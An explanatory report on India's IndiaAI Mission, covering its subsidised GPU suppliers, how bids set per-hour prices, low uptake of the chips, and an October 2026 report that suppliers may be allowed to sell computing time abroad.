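# India's subsidised GPU suppliers and the plan to let them sell computing time abroad

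## What was reported in October 2026, and what is the IndiaAI Mission?

The IndiaAI Mission is a five-year government programme, begun in March 2024, to support the development of artificial intelligence in India. The largest part of its budget goes on cheap computing time. Private companies install the specialised chips used for AI, approved Indian users rent them by the hour, and the government pays part of the bill. In October 2026 officials told a newspaper that the government would probably encourage these companies to also sell computing time to customers abroad, because too few people in India were using it.

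### The report of 12 October 2026

In *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), Aashish Aryan of Business Standard, an Indian financial daily, reported on the companies that won bids to supply graphics processing units (GPUs) under the IndiaAI Mission. According to his sources, the government is likely to encourage these companies to offer computing capacity to anyone in the world at commercial rates, which supplier and customer would agree between themselves, without subsidy. Aryan counts 14 suppliers. Some, such as Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, belong to India's largest business groups, while others, such as E2E Networks and NxtGen, are smaller data-centre and cloud firms.

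A senior official said there was not enough uptake of GPUs in India "right now", and the suppliers needed to find the right commercial value for the chips they had installed. The suppliers asked the government to let them sell abroad, and the official said it agreed so that they would stay profitable until Indian demand picks up. Aryan does not report what would happen to foreign contracts then, or whether Indian users would have priority access to the chips.

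The government's role is also a little unclear. Aryan's opening sentence describes the government as *encouraging* the companies, but the official described a request to *allow* the sales. If the suppliers needed permission and now have it, their contracts or government policy has changed. If they were already free to sell abroad, encouragement costs the government nothing and may not change much.

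All of this comes from a few officials whom Aryan does not name, and he describes the plan throughout as "likely". He cites no order, circular or amended contract, and quotes no supplier. Nearly eight weeks later, in early December 2026, there is still no sign of a formal order, a ministerial statement or a follow-up report on foreign sales. Ashwini Vaishnaw, who heads the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs the mission, spoke to reporters on 6 November. His remarks in Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* concern AI applications, the semiconductor programme and plans for an Indian-designed GPU. Three days later, Aryan wrote about the mission again in Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026), where officials discuss getting defence and aerospace bodies to use Indian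 models but foreign sales are not mentioned. The lack of further news is weak evidence either way, since a supplier may not need a government order to sign a foreign customer.

The October article also reported that the government would buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winners of its latest bidding round. This has firmer support than the plan for foreign sales, which no named person has backed. On 8 October, four days before the article, Vaishnaw said in a public speech that the government would guarantee GPU usage for up to five years, in phases (Business Standard, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, 2026).

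Aryan counts 14 suppliers, ten from the first round of bidding and four from the second. But in July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had empanelled 15, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. Empanelled companies are on a list of approved suppliers but aren't promised any orders. The fifteenth company may have joined in the third round of bidding.

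### GPUs, GPU-hours, lakh and crore

Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens. A GPU carries out a very large number of simple calculations at the same time, and this turned out to be what AI models need, both in training, when a model learns from data, and afterwards, when people use it. The physicist-turned-columnist's comparison in the Indian press is with cooking:

 the chips are the stove and the data are the ingredients, writes Nishant Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*. Official Indian totals of "GPUs" also take in other AI chips. Aryan lists Intel, Amazon's cloud arm AWS and Google among the manufacturers, next to Nvidia and AMD, and one of his officials quotes an hourly price for Intel's Gaudi 2, which is an AI accelerator and not strictly a GPU.

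Few users buy such chips outright. They are expensive, and a handful of global technology companies hold most of them, according to Business Standard's (2026) explainer on the mission. The chips also need a data centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, counts specialised software, networks and data storage as parts of "compute" along with the chips. Demand from any one user comes in bursts. A startup may want several hundred GPUs for a few weeks of training and then hardly any. Sahdev estimates that a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap within about eight.

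Users who rent avoid all that, and the owner bears the risk. If nobody rents a GPU for an hour, the owner cannot store that hour and sell it later.

The unit of sale is the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. A startup that runs 100 GPUs day and night for ten days uses 24,000 GPU-hours.

Indian budgets and prices use lakh (one hundred thousand) and crore (ten million). At the exchange rate when the mission began, about ₹83 to the dollar, ₹1 lakh was worth about $1,200 and ₹1 crore about $120,000.

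### The mission and its budget

The Cabinet approved the mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, about $1.25 billion at the time. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told the upper house of Parliament in a written answer that the money covers five years (Rajya Sabha, 2024). That takes the mission to about March 2029. IndiaAI, a unit of the Digital India Corporation, manages the mission day to day.

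The government's announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, lists seven components, starting with computing capacity. The others are a centre for developing Indian AI models, a platform for datasets, support for applications, training courses, finance for startups, and work on safe and trusted AI. The components support one another to some extent, since companies that train models are the obvious customers for computing time. By November 2026 the government had approved 20 Indian models, which 12 startups are developing.

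About ₹4,568 crore of the total (some $550 million at the 2024 exchange rate), or 44%, was for computing, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Sahdev cites a similar share, "over 40 per cent", which Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research body, derived from the breakdown the government gave the lower house in December 2024. Sahdev thinks this is the wrong priority. He argues that computing gets cheaper every year without any help from India, while good data in Indian languages has to be deliberately produced. If the price of computing keeps falling, suppliers with unsold hours also have good reason to find buyers soon.

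In 2024 the worry was that India had too few GPUs. Business Standard's *Govt invites bids to empanel AI infra providers under Rs 10,372cr mission* (2024), a news agency report on the first tender, reported an estimate that GPU time cost about twice as much in India as in countries with many GPUs. The Cabinet responded with a target of 10,000 or more GPUs, which the government and private companies would provide in partnership.

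The suppliers passed that target quickly. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) announced more than 18,000 GPUs in January 2025. According to *India’s AI Moment* (2026), from the government press office PIB, the figure was above 38,000 by February 2026, and Vaishnaw promised 20,000 more "in the coming weeks". The mission set out to relieve a shortage of chips, but two and a half years later the official who spoke to Aryan in October described having too few customers.

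### Who may apply, who owns the chips and who pays

Only certain groups qualify for the subsidy. A parliamentary answer published by the Rajya Sabha (2025) lists academia, startups, researchers, small and medium-sized businesses, governments, public sector agencies and "other entities approved by IndiaAI". Students also qualify. IndiaAI can approve other kinds of users, but the officials' plan would not extend the subsidy to foreign customers, who would pay commercial rates.

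Suppliers buy and run most of the chips, and the government subsidises their use. Sahdev's line that the mission "has bought a great many stoves", a metaphor for the chips, could wrongly suggest that the state owns most of them.

Companies bid a price per GPU-hour for each type of chip. The lowest bid is called the L1 price, and the other bidders must match it to supply that chip. A user applies to IndiaAI with a project. If IndiaAI approves it, the user runs the work on a supplier's machines. IndiaAI pays a share of the cost of the time used, up to the approved subsidy, and the user pays the rest.

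The government pays up to 40% of the cost, according to a 2025 parliamentary answer, which also gives an average L1 price of ₹115 per GPU-hour. At that price, a startup using 24,000 GPU-hours would be charged ₹27.6 lakh, or about $33,000 at the 2024 exchange rate. The government would pay up to ₹11.04 lakh and the startup at least ₹16.56 lakh. The startup's minimum is ₹69 an hour, close to the subsidised rate of about ₹65 that officials usually quote.

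The supplier receives the full ₹115 either way, but only for hours that somebody uses. The 2024 tender document stated that IndiaAI would pay for "utilised" services, and that the invitation to bid was not an offer to buy anything. "In effect, we have underwritten the market", S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said in Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*, so that researchers, startups and students can afford AI computing. That is a fair description for users, but it overstates what the original terms gave suppliers. An underwriter normally bears the loss when something fails to sell, and here the supplier bears it. The five-year purchase would shift some of that risk to the government.

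Some of the machines may not be privately owned. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports on a government summary from August 2026 that mentions an order for an AI system of 1.1 exaflops, roughly a billion billion calculations per second. Vaishnaw also said in October that the government would take on 3,000 of the next 10,000 GPUs directly, for its own use. Neither statement makes clear whether the state will own or rent these machines.

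The question of foreign sales arises because the 38,000 chips are privately owned. Jio, Yotta, E2E and the other suppliers have to pay for the chips and lose money when they sit idle, while the subsidy reaches them only through approved Indian users. When there are too few of those users, the suppliers have a strong reason to look for other customers, which fits the official's account that the request came from them. If the government had bought the chips and put them in public data centres, taxpayers would bear the loss from idle hours, and selling those hours abroad would mean renting out public property.

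## How are the suppliers chosen, and how is the price set?

Bidding decides both, but a company has to pass a technical screening before IndiaAI looks at its price.

### From invitation to approved supplier

IndiaAI published its first invitation, a "request for empanelment", on 16 August 2024. More than 50 companies attended a meeting for prospective bidders later that month, according to IndiaAI. Some companies objected that the terms were too restrictive for smaller firms. The ministry then lowered the minimum turnover for bidders and changed the chip specifications, as the startup news site Inc42 reported in *IndiaAI Mission*. By the extended deadline of 28 November, 19 companies had bid.

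IndiaAI's *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024) required each bid to have a technical and a financial part. Officials looked at the technical part first. Six companies failed an initial eligibility check. The other 13 presented their plans to a technical committee, which passed ten. IndiaAI opened only those ten companies' price offers, on 22 January 2025, so a low price could not make up for failing the screening. Rejected companies could apply again, and Cyfuture, Ishan Infotech and Sify got through in the next round after failing in this one.

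The successful bidders received letters of intent on 7 February 2025 and had six months to make their chips available, according to Communications Today's *The IndiaAI GPU procurement makes progress*. Empanelment lasts 36 months and can be extended by 12 if both sides agree. If the term began on the date of the letters, it ends in February 2028, or February 2029 with the extension. A company that bought new chips for the mission therefore has three or four years to earn back the cost from approved users.

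### How bids become a price

Bidders quote a separate price for each combination of chip type, number of chips per machine (one, two, four or eight) and rental length. Nvidia's H100, which developers widely use to train large AI models, comes in three versions (SXM, PCIe and NVL) that differ mainly in how the chips connect to one another. In the first round, E2E Networks made the lowest bid for a single H100 SXM: ₹170 an hour on demand, ₹149 with a one-month reservation, ₹139 with six months and ₹130 with a year, which is almost a quarter less than the on-demand price.

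Each of these categories has its own L1 price. Under the rules MeitY published with the results, the company that bid the L1 price joins the list ahead of those that match it.

Communications Today reports that the lowest (L1) bidder for a type of chip also receives all requests for it until its capacity runs out, and that the remaining suppliers then take turns. A supplier must connect its systems to IndiaAI's online portal before it can receive any orders, and by late April 2025 only Yotta, E2E and NxtGen had done so. The order in which suppliers receive requests hardly matters when demand is strong, but when demand is weak, the L1 bidder may be busy while companies that accepted the same price have no subsidised customers. Those companies would gain the most from selling abroad.

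Very large jobs are an exception, because most suppliers are too small for them. In early May 2025 Yotta received 4,096 H100s for Sarvam AI, a startup the government had just chosen to build a large Indian language model, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Yotta had not made the lowest bid for any chip in the first round, but it has 8,192 H100s on IndiaAI's list, more than twice as many as any other supplier.

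IndiaAI periodically reopens the bidding so that prices can follow the market. It planned to do this every quarter, and new offers had to be at or below the existing L1 price, according to MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025). The table compares the lowest on-demand bids for a single chip in the first two rounds, taken from MeitY's January 2025 list and PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The last column shows the second-round price after the full 40% subsidy.

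| Chip | Round one, ₹ per hour | Round two, ₹ per hour | User pays, ₹ per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia B200 | no bid | 323.00 | 193.80 |
| AMD MI300X | 210.28 | 168.22 | 100.93 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 170.00 | 153.00 | 91.80 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140.00 | 140.00 | 84.00 |
| Nvidia A100 80GB | 151.00 | 135.90 | 81.54 |
| Nvidia L40S | 75.00 | 67.50 | 40.50 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 64.00 | 57.60 | 34.56 |
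| Nvidia L4 | 50.00 | 45.07 | 27.04 |

Cyfuture made the lowest second-round bids for the H100 SXM, the A100, the L40S and the Gaudi 2, and each of them is exactly 10% below the first-round price. Its bid for the MI300X is exactly 20% below. It looks as though Cyfuture started from the published prices and took off a round percentage, and didn't work upwards from what each chip costs to run. (The fourth round, in April 2026, cut the B200 price by exactly 10% as well, and Telecom Live's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026) reports that executives at some of the qualified bidders doubted such prices could last.)

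A small supplier can set the price for everyone. Cyfuture has 168 H100s on IndiaAI's list, about 1% of the total, but any company that wanted to supply the SXM version had to match its price of ₹153 per GPU-hour. That price was still in force in March 2026, when IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* listed an eight-GPU machine at ₹1,224 an hour.

In other categories the L1 price doesn't reflect much competition. Locuz set the first-round price for a machine with eight PCIe H100s at ₹9,966 an hour, or ₹1,246 per chip, more than seven times what E2E asked for an H100 SXM. MeitY doesn't list the losing bids, but the most likely explanation is that few or no companies bid against Locuz. In the second round Vensysco offered the same kind of machine for ₹2,008 an hour. Competition is also limited for the B200, because Yotta is the only supplier that has any.

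Some other prices in the second-round list are odd. A machine with four H200s cost ₹1,360 an hour, more than the ₹1,125 for one with eight, because the two machines are separate categories. A single H200 was cheaper than an H100, although it is the newer chip and has more memory. The NVL version of the H100 was listed at ₹168.74, above the first-round price of ₹140, which seems to break the rule that new bids must not exceed the old L1. PIB gives no reason. Perhaps the list records only the lowest new bids, and the ₹140 offer still stood.

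The L1 prices are more useful than the discounts MeitY printed next to them. E2E charged ₹170 per chip whether a customer rented one H100 SXM or eight, but MeitY lists the discount as 65% for one and 88% for eight because the "market price" it used for the eight-chip machine was far higher per chip.

### One GPU-hour, from application to bill

An Indian startup that wants to train a model on H100s registers on the portal with a government digital identity and uploads documents to prove that it qualifies. After an official checks them, the startup submits a project proposal describing its technical approach, expected impact and estimated service needs.

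According to IndiaAI, the portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, which a machine with eight GPUs would use in 26 days of continuous running. Larger requests go to a committee. Applicants submit them between the 1st and the 25th of the month, and the committee publishes its list of approved users on about the 10th of the next month. A startup that applies on the 1st can therefore wait almost six weeks. It then has 30 days to start using the service before the approval expires.

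At the second-round price, an hour on one H100 SXM costs ₹153. The government pays up to ₹61.20 of that, and the startup pays the remaining ₹91.80. For 24,000 GPU-hours, the startup would pay about ₹22 lakh, compared with ₹16.56 lakh at the average L1 price.

The ₹91.80 figure matches what the government told Parliament in July 2025. The news agency IANS, in a report also titled *IndiaAI Mission*, gave the subsidised price of an H100 as ₹92 an hour.

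In the October 2026 article on foreign sales, one of the officials told Business Standard that suppliers could not offer the L1 price to companies abroad, "since that is subsidised by the government". This is confusing, because the L1 price is what the supplier asked for in its own bid, and the subsidy comes off the user's bill afterwards. Suppliers may have good reasons to charge foreign customers more than L1, but losing the subsidy isn't one of them, because a foreign customer paying ₹153 an hour would bring in exactly as much as a subsidised Indian one.

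The 40% limit may not apply to everybody. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed person "directly familiar" with the matter as saying that startups building foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) get all their computing time free, and that the 40% rate covers other work, such as running finished models. Sarvam's reported terms are different. According to veda.ng, a personal website that relays press reports, the subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, or 40%, of Sarvam's ₹246.71 crore bill for using 4,096 H100s for six months. veda.ng adds that the subsidy took the form of debentures, a kind of loan, that could convert into a 1–2% government stake in the company. Sarvam may have received the rest of the money through the mission's separate programme for Indian models, which offers grants and equity investment,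 but this is a guess.

Sarvam's six months on 4,096 chips comes to nearly 18 million GPU-hours, so its bill works out at between ₹137 and ₹140 per GPU-hour. The first-round L1 price for an H100 SXM reserved for six months was ₹139. If the reported figures are right, Sarvam, the biggest known customer, was charged almost exactly the official price, whether it or someone else paid.

### What the averages of ₹115 and ₹65 leave out

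Officials rarely quote prices for individual chips. They prefer to cite averages of ₹115 before the subsidy and ₹65 after it, but 40% off ₹115 leaves ₹69. A subsidised average of ₹65 implies an average L1 price of about ₹108, which is plausible after the cuts in the second round. Business Standard, however, still gives the average after three rounds as nearly ₹115. The newspaper may have repeated an old number, since MeitY published that figure in March 2025, before the second round. Expensive new chips such as the B200 could also have cancelled out the cuts.

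A bigger difficulty is that the ministry's average prices don't fit together if both count every chip equally. MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a February 2025 answer to Parliament, gives an average of ₹115.85 for all GPUs and ₹150 for "high precision" ones, the more powerful chips. It says 15,120 of the 18,693 GPUs on offer were high precision. Even if the other 3,573 had cost nothing, the overall average would have been ₹121. The ministry doesn't explain its method. It may have averaged over types of chip and lengths of rental, which would give a cheap chip that hardly any supplier has as much weight as the H100.

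The ₹65 average is a poor guide to what a startup training a large model will pay, which is ₹92 an hour for an H100 and about ₹194 for a B200. In February 2026, the government's Press Information Bureau wrote that more than 38,000 "high-end" GPUs were available at ₹65 an hour, without mentioning that this was an average.

Business Standard's other figure, around ₹140 for an H100, is correct for the NVL version of the chip, for which NxtGen bid ₹140 in the first round. The SXM version, which IndiaAI recommends for training foundation models, cost ₹170 then and ₹153 from the second round on.

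### The first three rounds of bidding

The ten companies that passed the first round offered a total of 18,693 GPUs. This figure includes every GPU they proposed, whatever the price, although Business Standard gives it as the number the government approved them to supply. According to MeitY, they had offered 14,517 GPUs at L1 (lowest-bid) prices by March 2025. The owners of the other 4,176 had presumably not agreed to match the lowest bid.

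In May PIB gave another first-round total, 18,417 "empanelled" GPUs, without saying why it had risen. The simplest explanation is that more bidders had accepted the L1 prices by then, since the new total is only 276 below the number originally offered.

The second round opened on 21 February 2025 and closed at the end of April. According to *All seven bidders clear technical evaluation stage in the second round*, all seven bidders passed the technical stage and offered about 18,000 GPUs in total, of which officials expected to get 15,000. Three of the seven (Locuz, Vensysco and Yotta) were already suppliers. On 30 May Vaishnaw announced 15,916 additional GPUs, bringing the total to 34,333. More than half of the additional GPUs were B200s from Yotta.

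Officials then expected a third round of about the same size. Aryan (2025), in *India Likely to Possess 46K GPUs in a Fortnight*, reported that they were counting on around 46,000 GPUs by 10 June, nearly 12,000 more than they had. The round added about 3,850. According to *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*, an article from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), Sify offered 2,500 chips, Locuz offered 1,300 H100s, and Ishan Infotech offered 50 of Google's Trillium chips. Vensysco lowered its prices but offered no new hardware.

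No new company joined in the third round. RackBank and Teleglobal tried to join but failed, according to StartupTalky's *IndiaAI to Procure 3,800+ GPUs in Third Tender to Boost AI Infrastructure*.

Prices changed little this time. The H100 SXM, A100 80GB and B200 cost the same on demand in March 2026 as in May 2025, while the price of a pair of H200s fell from ₹680 to ₹510 an hour.

Adding the third round to 34,333 gives 38,183 GPUs. The government told Parliament in March 2026 that it had "onboarded" 38,231 (Lokmat Times, 2026). The difference of 48 goes back to July 2025, when the official total had already risen from 34,333 to 34,381.

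### The 14 suppliers, and a fifteenth

An undated table from IndiaAI has a higher total again, 45,081 chips. It is the most detailed public list of who offers what.

| Supplier | Joined in round | Chips listed | Largest holdings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yotta Data Services | One | 17,408 | 8,192 H100, 8,192 B200 |
| Locuz Enterprise Solutions | One | 4,400 | 2,100 H200, 2,000 H100 |
| E2E Networks | One | 3,401 | 2,304 H200 |
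| Vensysco Technologies | One | 2,400 | 2,000 H100 |
| NxtGen | One | 1,080 | 512 H200, 512 MI325X |
| Tata Communications | One | 1,060 | 448 H200 |
| CtrlS Datacenters | One | 1,004 | 620 H100 |
| CMS Computers | One | 1,000 | 700 H100 |
| Jio Platforms | One | 1,000 | 752 H200 |
| Orient Technologies | One | 1,000 | 700 H100 |
| Ishan Infotech | Two | 5,552 | 4,548 Google Trillium |
| Sify Digital Services | Two | 3,504 | 1,200 H200 |
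| Cyfuture India | Two | 1,232 | 400 A100 |
| Netmagic IT Services | Two | 1,040 | 496 H100 |

Two companies seem to account for most of the gap between 38,231 and 45,081. The table lists 4,548 Trillium chips for Ishan Infotech, although the third round added only 1,050, including 1,000 from Sify. E2E offered 1,353 chips in the first round and now has 3,401.

Yotta accounts for 39% of the chips. Seven of the other suppliers have between 1,000 and 1,080 each, which suggests that 1,000 was the minimum bid and that they offered little more than they had to. They include Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, whose parent groups could afford more. The seven stand to lose much less than Yotta if they fail to find customers.

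Some of the suppliers don't run their own chips. IndiaAI names Google Cloud as the cloud provider behind Ishan Infotech and Sify, which together have 9,056 chips, a fifth of the total. CMS, Locuz, Orient and Vensysco each list exactly 100 Trainium and 200 Inferentia chips, which Amazon designs, and the official price lists use Amazon's product names for them. These four are probably reselling Amazon's cloud, at least for those chips. Permission to sell abroad would make little difference to this capacity, because Google and Amazon already rent out computing time worldwide, but it matters for companies like Yotta and E2E, which have bought their own chips.

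Netmagic, now part of the Japanese group NTT, bid in a consortium with NTT's Indian data-centre company and a smaller cloud firm, Neysa. The suppliers' data centres are in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*.

Vaishnaw told Parliament in July 2026 that there were fifteen suppliers, as ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission*, and the government repeated the number in August. Neither statement named the suppliers. The third round admitted nobody new, so the fifteenth most likely joined in the fourth. Nine companies passed that round's technical stage, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*, and three of them, Paradigmit Technology Services, RackBank and UrsaCompute, were not yet suppliers. One of these may then have matched the L1 price. Officials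 may instead have begun to count Neysa separately from Netmagic.

### GPUs offered and GPUs installed

All the official totals so far count chips that suppliers have offered. A supplier can win a place on the list with hardware it has not yet bought, which is why the letters of intent came with a deadline.

In February 2025 MeitY told Parliament that 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round were already installed and available "for immediate use". Indian Infrastructure's supplier-by-supplier account from the middle of 2025 makes this hard to believe. Jio was still buying its chips, and CtrlS had shown purchase orders but had not confirmed any installation. Yotta had received about 4,300 H100s in early May and was waiting for 2,592 more by 10 July. If these were all new deliveries, Yotta alone was still missing nearly 6,900 chips in February, more than the 4,232 that MeitY's figure left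 outstanding across all suppliers. MeitY may have counted machines that the bidders already owned and were using for other customers.

Indian Infrastructure reports that suppliers had installed about 17,300 of 34,333 GPUs, or roughly half, by mid-2025. Yotta had installed nearly 50% of its chips, NxtGen 51% and Cyfuture 4%. Cyfuture's low figure doesn't show that it was late, because the second-round suppliers had had only a few weeks. But before it had obtained most of its chips, its bids had lowered the H100 price for all suppliers, including those that had already paid for theirs.

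No later count of installed chips has appeared. In March 2026 the government reported 38,231 GPUs as "onboarded". It doesn't define the word, but the total equals the sum of what suppliers offered in three rounds. The number installed is probably well above 17,300 by now, because the first-round companies had to finish by 7 August 2025. IndiaAI seems to have worked with a somewhat lower total than the public one. It counted 33,099 GPUs as "committed" in a letter to suppliers that the Economic Times obtained, according to veda.ng.

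## Is there too little demand for these GPUs in India?

In the latest detailed count, from early 2026, Indian users had taken up only 22% of the GPUs that suppliers had committed to the mission. It is hard to tell whether this is because Indian companies don't want the computing time, since the figures don't distinguish startups that gave up on the application process from those that never needed a GPU.

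### How many of the chips are in use?

The 22% comes from IndiaAI's letter to suppliers, which counted 33,099 GPUs as committed. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of these to projects, and 7,418 were in use, according to veda.ng's account of the Economic Times report. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) summarised the findings on 4 March, so the letter was written by then.

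Two other counts are higher. IndiaAI's portal showed more than half of the GPUs as allocated in late 2025. (The exact date is uncertain, but IndiaAI's chief executive was still expecting a batch of B200s in January.) In February, the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) put the number of GPUs "in use" at twice the letter's figure.

| Date | GPUs | Share | What the count covers |
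| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | 21,986 of 38,183 | 57.58% | Allocated, on IndiaAI's portal |
| 7 February 2026 | 15,114 of about 40,000 | 38% | "In use", in the Takshashila article |
| By 4 March 2026 | 12,638 of 33,099 | 38% | Assigned to projects, in IndiaAI's letter |
| By 4 March 2026 | 7,418 of 33,099 | 22% | Used, in IndiaAI's letter |

The Takshashila share is the same as the letter's share for assigned chips, so the institution may have counted every assigned GPU as one in use. The drop from 21,986 to 12,638 within a few months is harder to explain. Some projects had probably ended, since Sarvam's 4,096 H100s were for only six months. The portal may also keep old allocations in its total. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists the date and duration of each allocation, which suggests a running list, while the letter seems to give the figure for a single date.

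No newer count of GPUs in use has appeared. The official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake" but gave no number, and much could have changed in the seven months since.

The ₹761 crore in GPU subsidies that the trade press described as "disbursed" in late 2025 is more likely the amount IndiaAI had promised to approved projects. IndiaAI can't have paid out that much, because by 9 February 2026 it had received only ₹400.94 crore for all its activities, according to a parliamentary answer that veda.ng cites. IndiaAI's user page lists a later and larger sum, ₹1,325.87 crore, under the heading "Total Subsidy Allocated". That total dates from May 2026 at the latest.

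The same problem probably affects an earlier figure, Outlook Business's mid-2025 total of about ₹111.85 crore in subsidies disbursed. Sarvam's reported subsidy of ₹98.68 crore would account for 88% of that total, but only 1,504 of Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs were running in June 2025, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*.

IndiaAI pays only for the GPU hours people use, so slow uptake leaves money unspent. The government cut its estimate of the mission's 2025–26 spending from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, as the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the following year. The cut is consistent with idle GPUs, but it covers the whole mission, and other components may also have been slow.

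### Does 93.18 lakh GPU-hours make sense?

In July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the mission had supported 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission*. The government repeated both numbers in August.

That is surprisingly few hours for a portal that had been open for 16 months. Spread over 38,231 GPUs, the total comes to 244 hours each, or about ten days of continuous use. It is also only about half of Sarvam's allocation of nearly 18 million GPU-hours.

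The subsidy totals don't fit the count of hours either. Dividing the late-2025 total of ₹761 crore by 9.318 million hours gives ₹817 per GPU-hour, and the later total gives ₹1,423. An hour on a B200, one of the most expensive chips in the scheme, cost ₹323 in the second round before any subsidy. Both subsidy totals are older than the count of hours, and a total from July would presumably be higher, which would make the mismatch worse.

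Perhaps somebody wrote "hours" for "days". In that case the government has sanctioned about 224 million GPU-hours, and the subsidy per hour becomes believable:

| Subsidy total | Per hour, if the unit is GPU-hours | Per hour, if the unit is GPU-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ₹761 crore (late 2025) | ₹817 | ₹34 |
| ₹1,325.87 crore (by May 2026) | ₹1,423 | ₹59 |

The ₹59 is close to ₹61.20, which is 40% of the price of an H100 SXM. But ANI's reports on both answers give the unit as GPU-hours, and IndiaAI also counts users' requests in GPU-hours, so it would be odd for the ministry to switch to GPU-days and label them GPU-hours.

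Alternatively, the unit may be right, but the total may leave out the companies that are building Indian models. ANI's August report, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, lists the 20 model proposals separately from the 237 projects. If the government also counts them separately, the total would exclude Sarvam's 18 million hours. The average project would then have about 39,000 GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU machine for almost seven months, which is a sensible amount for a university group or a government department. At the H100 rate, the subsidy for all 237 projects would be only about ₹57 crore, so nearly all the rest of the subsidy would have to go to the model builders. This is possible if they get their computing time free, as Outlook Business's unnamed source said, but it is harder to reconcile with the 40% subsidy reported for Sarvam.

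ANI's reports don't show which explanation is right. The omission of the model builders seems slightly more likely, because it doesn't require the ministry to have made a mistake, but ₹59 and ₹61.20 are so close that the other explanation is hard to dismiss.

If the sanctioned total is measured in hours, it would keep about 1,060 GPUs busy for a year, less than 3% of those in the scheme, and hardly anybody apart from the model builders is using the scheme. If it is measured in days, it would keep about 25,500 GPUs busy, two-thirds of those in the scheme. Indian users would then have asked for plenty of computing time, and the problem would be that they have not yet used most of it.

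### Why are so many chips idle?

According to IndiaAI's letter, 25,681 of the 33,099 GPUs that suppliers had committed were not in use. IndiaAI had not assigned 20,461 (80%) of these unused GPUs. The other 5,220 had completed the approval process but were still idle. So most of the problem arises before a project gets its GPUs, either because too few users apply, because IndiaAI is slow to approve them, or because the chips aren't ready.

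#### Few companies train large models

Thousands of GPUs at a time are useful mainly to companies that train large models, and India has few such companies. The mission is supporting only 12 startups in this work. Sarvam's allocation alone equalled 55% of all the GPUs in use in early 2026, so total use can rise or fall by thousands of chips when one company starts or finishes a training run.

Most other projects probably need much less. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 were for government bodies, 46 for startups and small and medium-sized businesses, 30 for early-stage startups and 27 for academics, according to IANS (2026). A government department running a translation system, for example, may need only a few GPUs.

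The research firm Rhodium Group also thinks demand is lacking. Its *Hyperscaler Heaven*, from October 2026, describes Indian computing capacity as "severely underutilized at home, despite subsidized rates", and the firm expects the country's new data centres to serve mostly global cloud companies. It adds that Indian efforts to build advanced models from scratch have run into difficulties, which makes Chinese models attractive as a starting point. If Indian companies build on Chinese models, their demand for GPUs may stay low for a while even if their AI products do well, because adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one.

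#### Approval is slow and the conditions are strict

The Takshashila Institution suspects that the low use "may simply be a result of bureaucratic hurdles". To qualify, a startup needs government recognition and a record of work in AI. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers each cited at least five times) or an equivalent number of citations. IndiaAI says students qualify under separate criteria, but the threshold may exclude researchers who have recently begun to publish. The institution also criticises the scheme's fixed quotas, its narrow choice of GPUs and its lack of standard software interfaces that would let users move work easily between providers.

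TelecomLive's summary also lists slow allocation among the causes. A company in a hurry may well pay more elsewhere to avoid waiting up to six weeks for the committee.

But there is little evidence that bureaucracy is the *main* obstacle. A long queue of undecided applications would suggest slow approval, and a short one a lack of interest, but the government's answers to Parliament, as the news agencies report them, count only approved projects. These rose from 190 in late March to 237 in late July, or about 12 a month, which could be due to either an overworked committee or a shortage of applicants. Small requests also skip the committee, so users making them should face less delay.

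The Takshashila Institution suggests giving users vouchers to spend with any cloud provider that meets certain standards. If the institution is right about the cause, vouchers would do more for Indian startups than foreign sales, which would help the suppliers but leave the application process as it is.

#### Users have GPUs assigned but don't use them

About 41% of the GPUs that IndiaAI had assigned were idle. TelecomLive's summary cites the "financial constraints of end-user companies", and large rentals are expensive even at subsidised rates. A startup would pay about ₹2.6 crore to rent 64 H100s for six months at ₹91.80 per GPU per hour. On the reported terms, Sarvam's share of its bill would have been ₹148 crore, unless it received other support.

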